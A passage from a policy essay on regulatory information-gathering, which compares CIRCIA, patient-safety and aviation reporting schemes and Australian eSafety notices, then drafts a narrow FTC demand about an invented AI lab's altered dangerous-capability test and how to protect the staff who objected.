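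The Act doesn't protect the patient's medical record or other original records. Some hospitals tried to extend its protection to incident reports that state law required them to keep, but the supreme courts of Kentucky (2014) and Florida (2017) refused.

The evidence on hospitals is mixed. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent further harm, though they were judging a service they had chosen. An earlier study by the same office found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't realised they should report an event. Legal protection doesn't help with that, and it wouldn't have helped OpenAI's leaders understand the warning signs they missed before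 the July intrusion.

### A reason to answer the first request

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) combines protection with compulsion most directly. Once its rules take effect, companies in fields such as energy and communications will have to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours.

Under the U.S. Code, nobody can obtain such a report through a public records request or use it as evidence in court. Regulators generally can't use it against the company either. Drafts and messages that the company created for the "sole purpose" of making the report have the same protection in court, but the company's server logs and ordinary emails remain open to discovery.

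If CISA thinks a company has hidden an incident, it first asks the company for information. An answer at this stage gets the same protection as a report. If the company gives no adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, and the U.S. Code lets the director pass the subpoenaed information to regulators or prosecutors. So even a company with something to hide is better off answering the first request. CISA must also publish how many requests and subpoenas it issues each year, which would let outsiders see how often companies stay silent.

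Nobody knows yet whether this will work. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so there are no figures on how many companies comply or how honestly they report.

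The draft final rule isn't public, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 post by the law firm Wiley, so it is unclear which AI companies it will cover. CIRCIA is also designed for victims, so in July's intrusion it would more naturally have applied to Hugging Face than to OpenAI, whose models did the damage.

An AI version would need to cover dangers that a lab discovers in its own models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a government coordinator who would receive reports of dangerous AI abilities and pass the important ones to agencies that could act on them. The paper argues that vague definitions could lead labs to report too little if they weren't sure the law would protect them, or too much if they feared a penalty for leaving something out.

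### The same questions every year

Unlike incident reports, regular questions can reach a company before something has gone wrong. If its rivals receive the same questions, the company also has less reason to treat them as an accusation.

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can order companies to explain how they meet the government's safety expectations, and it publishes a summary of their answers. In August 2022 it sent its first notices to companies including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Snap, asking what they did about child sexual abuse material. It published the results that December, far faster than the FTC did with its study of social media. The questions were similar, so readers could see, for example, that Snap typically took four minutes to act on a user's report while Microsoft took two days.

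In a later round, Google, which runs a frontier lab, told the regulator that over about eleven months it had received 258 user complaints about suspected terrorist material made with its Gemini AI, and 86 about suspected child abuse material. Google hadn't previously published these numbers, which count complaints rather than confirmed cases. In October 2025 the commissioner sent notices to four makers of companion chatbots, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. Companies that ignore a notice can be fined up to A$825,000 a day.

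Some companies still answer badly. The commissioner fined X A$610,500 in 2023 for missing or incomplete answers, and X challenged the notice in court and lost. In 2024 the regulator ordered several large companies to report every six months for two years. When it published the first results in August 2025, it complained that some companies still hadn't fixed gaps it had identified three years earlier. Publishing a weakness repeatedly doesn't force a company to fix it, but it makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

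The notices cover illegal and harmful online material, so they wouldn't reveal much about how a lab weighs catastrophic risk. The FTC could ask about that with 6(b) orders, and it has experience repeating a study. It has published regular reports on cigarette sales and advertising since 1967, and it orders the largest manufacturers to supply the figures. An agency normally needs clearance from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies identical questions, but there are few enough frontier labs that the FTC could avoid this step.

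If the FTC asked each lab every year how many written objections its staff had made to releases, a lab could try to lower the number by discouraging staff from putting objections in writing. A sudden fall from 30 objections to two would therefore give the FTC a reason to question the lab's staff.

### Rewriting a request for everything

Request 14 of the Alabama Attorney General's subpoena calls for OpenAI to produce all materials relating to any policy or oversight meant to ensure the safety of any evaluation of its models. The subpoena defines "relating to" as relevant "in any way". Suppose the FTC sent the invented lab a similar request and received 400,000 documents. Reading them at 50 an hour would take 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four people. AI could sort them much faster, but the best models come from the companies under FTC investigation and their rivals.

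A shorter demand could concentrate on the one release. Call the model M, and suppose that the lab first tested it for dangerous biological knowledge on April 6 and released it on April 20. The FTC should use a civil investigative demand, so that it can include written questions. Its main requests could fit on a page:

1. Produce the final risk assessment and system card for Model M, every draft of either, and every comment on a draft.
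2. Produce every written objection to the release of Model M or to the way the lab tested it, and every reply. Replace each objector's name with a code. If nobody replied to an objection, state that.
3. Produce every document in which someone who approved the release, or could have stopped it, gave reasons. Ask each of those people about conversations that affected the decision, including any about the release date, and describe them.
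4. State under oath which tests the lab's policy required, or its staff proposed, that the lab did not run or finish. List every run of every dangerous-capability test on any version of Model M, with its score and any questions removed. For each omission or change, state who decided on it, why, and whether the release committee knew.

The first request would produce the draft that mentioned both scores, and the second would produce the biologist's message. The third might recover the chief executive's remark about the launch date. The chair might deny the conversation, but the FTC could then question him in person, and if he lied he would be committing perjury himself rather than leaving a gap in the company's answer. The fourth would require the lab to list the scores of 66 and 57 side by side.

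Asking for the replies also makes the demand fairer to a careful lab. If an engineer had given a good written explanation of why the removed questions were faulty, the lab would want the FTC to see it. Managers who expect investigators to ask for replies have a reason to write them.

The lab's lawyers will next ask whose files they have to search, people they call custodians. The FTC should choose them by what they did: everyone who ran or changed the test, the members of the release committee, the people who drafted the system card, and the chief executive. It should also name the testing team's chat channel and the server that stores test results. Searching the channel would turn up the biologist's message even if nobody lists her as a custodian.

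The search could run from March 1, when the team began planning the test, to May 20, a month after the release. The extra month matters because people sometimes write down their doubts only after a decision is final. A search limited to these dates would miss an argument about the same test on an earlier model, but the FTC could send a second demand if the first documents referred to one.

Before any of this, the FTC should send a letter telling the lab to keep its records. A company that expects an investigation generally has to keep relevant evidence anyway, but a letter makes it harder to claim that nobody had thought about the company's disappearing chats. The letter should also cover the raw test outputs and the exact version of Model M that the lab tested. With that version, an expert could rerun the test, much as Cooper's engineer took apart GM's old switches.

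An engineer who has run safety tests on AI models should help write the requests. The engineer would know to ask about changed prompts, removed questions and runs stopped early, where a lawyer might ask for "the score". The engineer should also attend the meeting where the lab's staff explain how they keep records, and ask where the system logs abandoned runs.

The codes are meant to avoid the list of names that Alabama requested. The lab's outside law firm could replace each objector's name with a label such as "Employee 4", and add the person's team and whether they took part in the decision. The label must stay the same in every document, so that a reader can see that one person objected three times. The law firm would keep the key. If the FTC needed a witness, it could first ask through the firm whether Employee 4 was willing to talk. (Alabama's instructions don't leave room for this,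 because they forbid OpenAI to mask any part of a document except privileged passages.)

Codes won't hide the biologist from her own managers, who can read the chat channel. In a small team, her job alone might identify her to outsiders. To help protect her from retaliation, the demand could also require the lab to state every six months for two years whether each coded employee had left or changed jobs, and why. Her managers could still fire her for a good reason, but they would have to give that reason under oath.

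### Amnesty, blind spots and unread files

Protection for people who report mistakes can turn into immunity. In January 2006 a contract mechanic died in an accident at El Paso, and the aviation reporting programme accepted the accident as if it were an honest mistake. After an FAA inspector complained, the DOT Office of Inspector General audited the programme and told the FAA to clarify which incidents to exclude and to remind employees that the programme was not an amnesty, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. An FAA investigation later found a similar problem in a programme for voluntary disclosures, where the office overseeing Southwest Airlines had wrongly accepted several events, including two accidents in 2019.

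In these cases, officials accepted events that the rules should have excluded. Clearer exclusions would help, as would checks by someone outside the office that deals with the company every week. The FTC can't protect a lab's documents from private lawsuits on its own, but Congress could do so by copying CIRCIA's "sole purpose" wording. People suing a lab then couldn't use a candid review that it wrote only for a safety agency, but the test scores, minutes and chat messages would not be protected. The review would also lose its protection if the release committee had used it to make its decision. This would stop a lab from doing all its real thinking in protected documents, as tobacco companies tried to do by sending research through their lawyers.

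Narrow requests have the opposite weakness, because they can miss problems that nobody suspects. The Meltons' lawyer began by asking GM about power steering, and a demand limited to steering would not have covered the ignition switch. A request for everything might have uncovered the switch problem if somebody had noticed the right page.

The FTC could ask a lab to list every model it released in a year, every dangerous-capability test it ran and every meeting of its release committee, which would take the lab little work. An investigator could then check the list for gaps and ask for the full file on two or three decisions. The investigator should choose at least one of these at random. Random choices would catch some problems that no insider had reported, and over several years they would show whether the notorious cases were typical.

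Third, an agency may not understand what it receives, or even read it. A 2012 audit found that the FAA was collecting controllers' reports without using them effectively to improve safety, though a union official told Claims Journal that the programme had identified problems. Companies commenting on CIRCIA worried that a broad definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA was also short of staff. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, described its hiring plans in September, while the agency was still finishing the rule.

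Agencies have trouble hiring experts partly because AI labs pay far more than the government does. But an agency doesn't need to employ a whole testing team permanently. The accident board's statute lets it hire experts for short periods and borrow staff from other departments, and Congress could give an AI investigator the same powers. A smaller demand also needs fewer readers. If the four requests produced 600 documents, one person could read them in 12 hours, and an engineer who knew the test could spend the rest of the week on the two scores.
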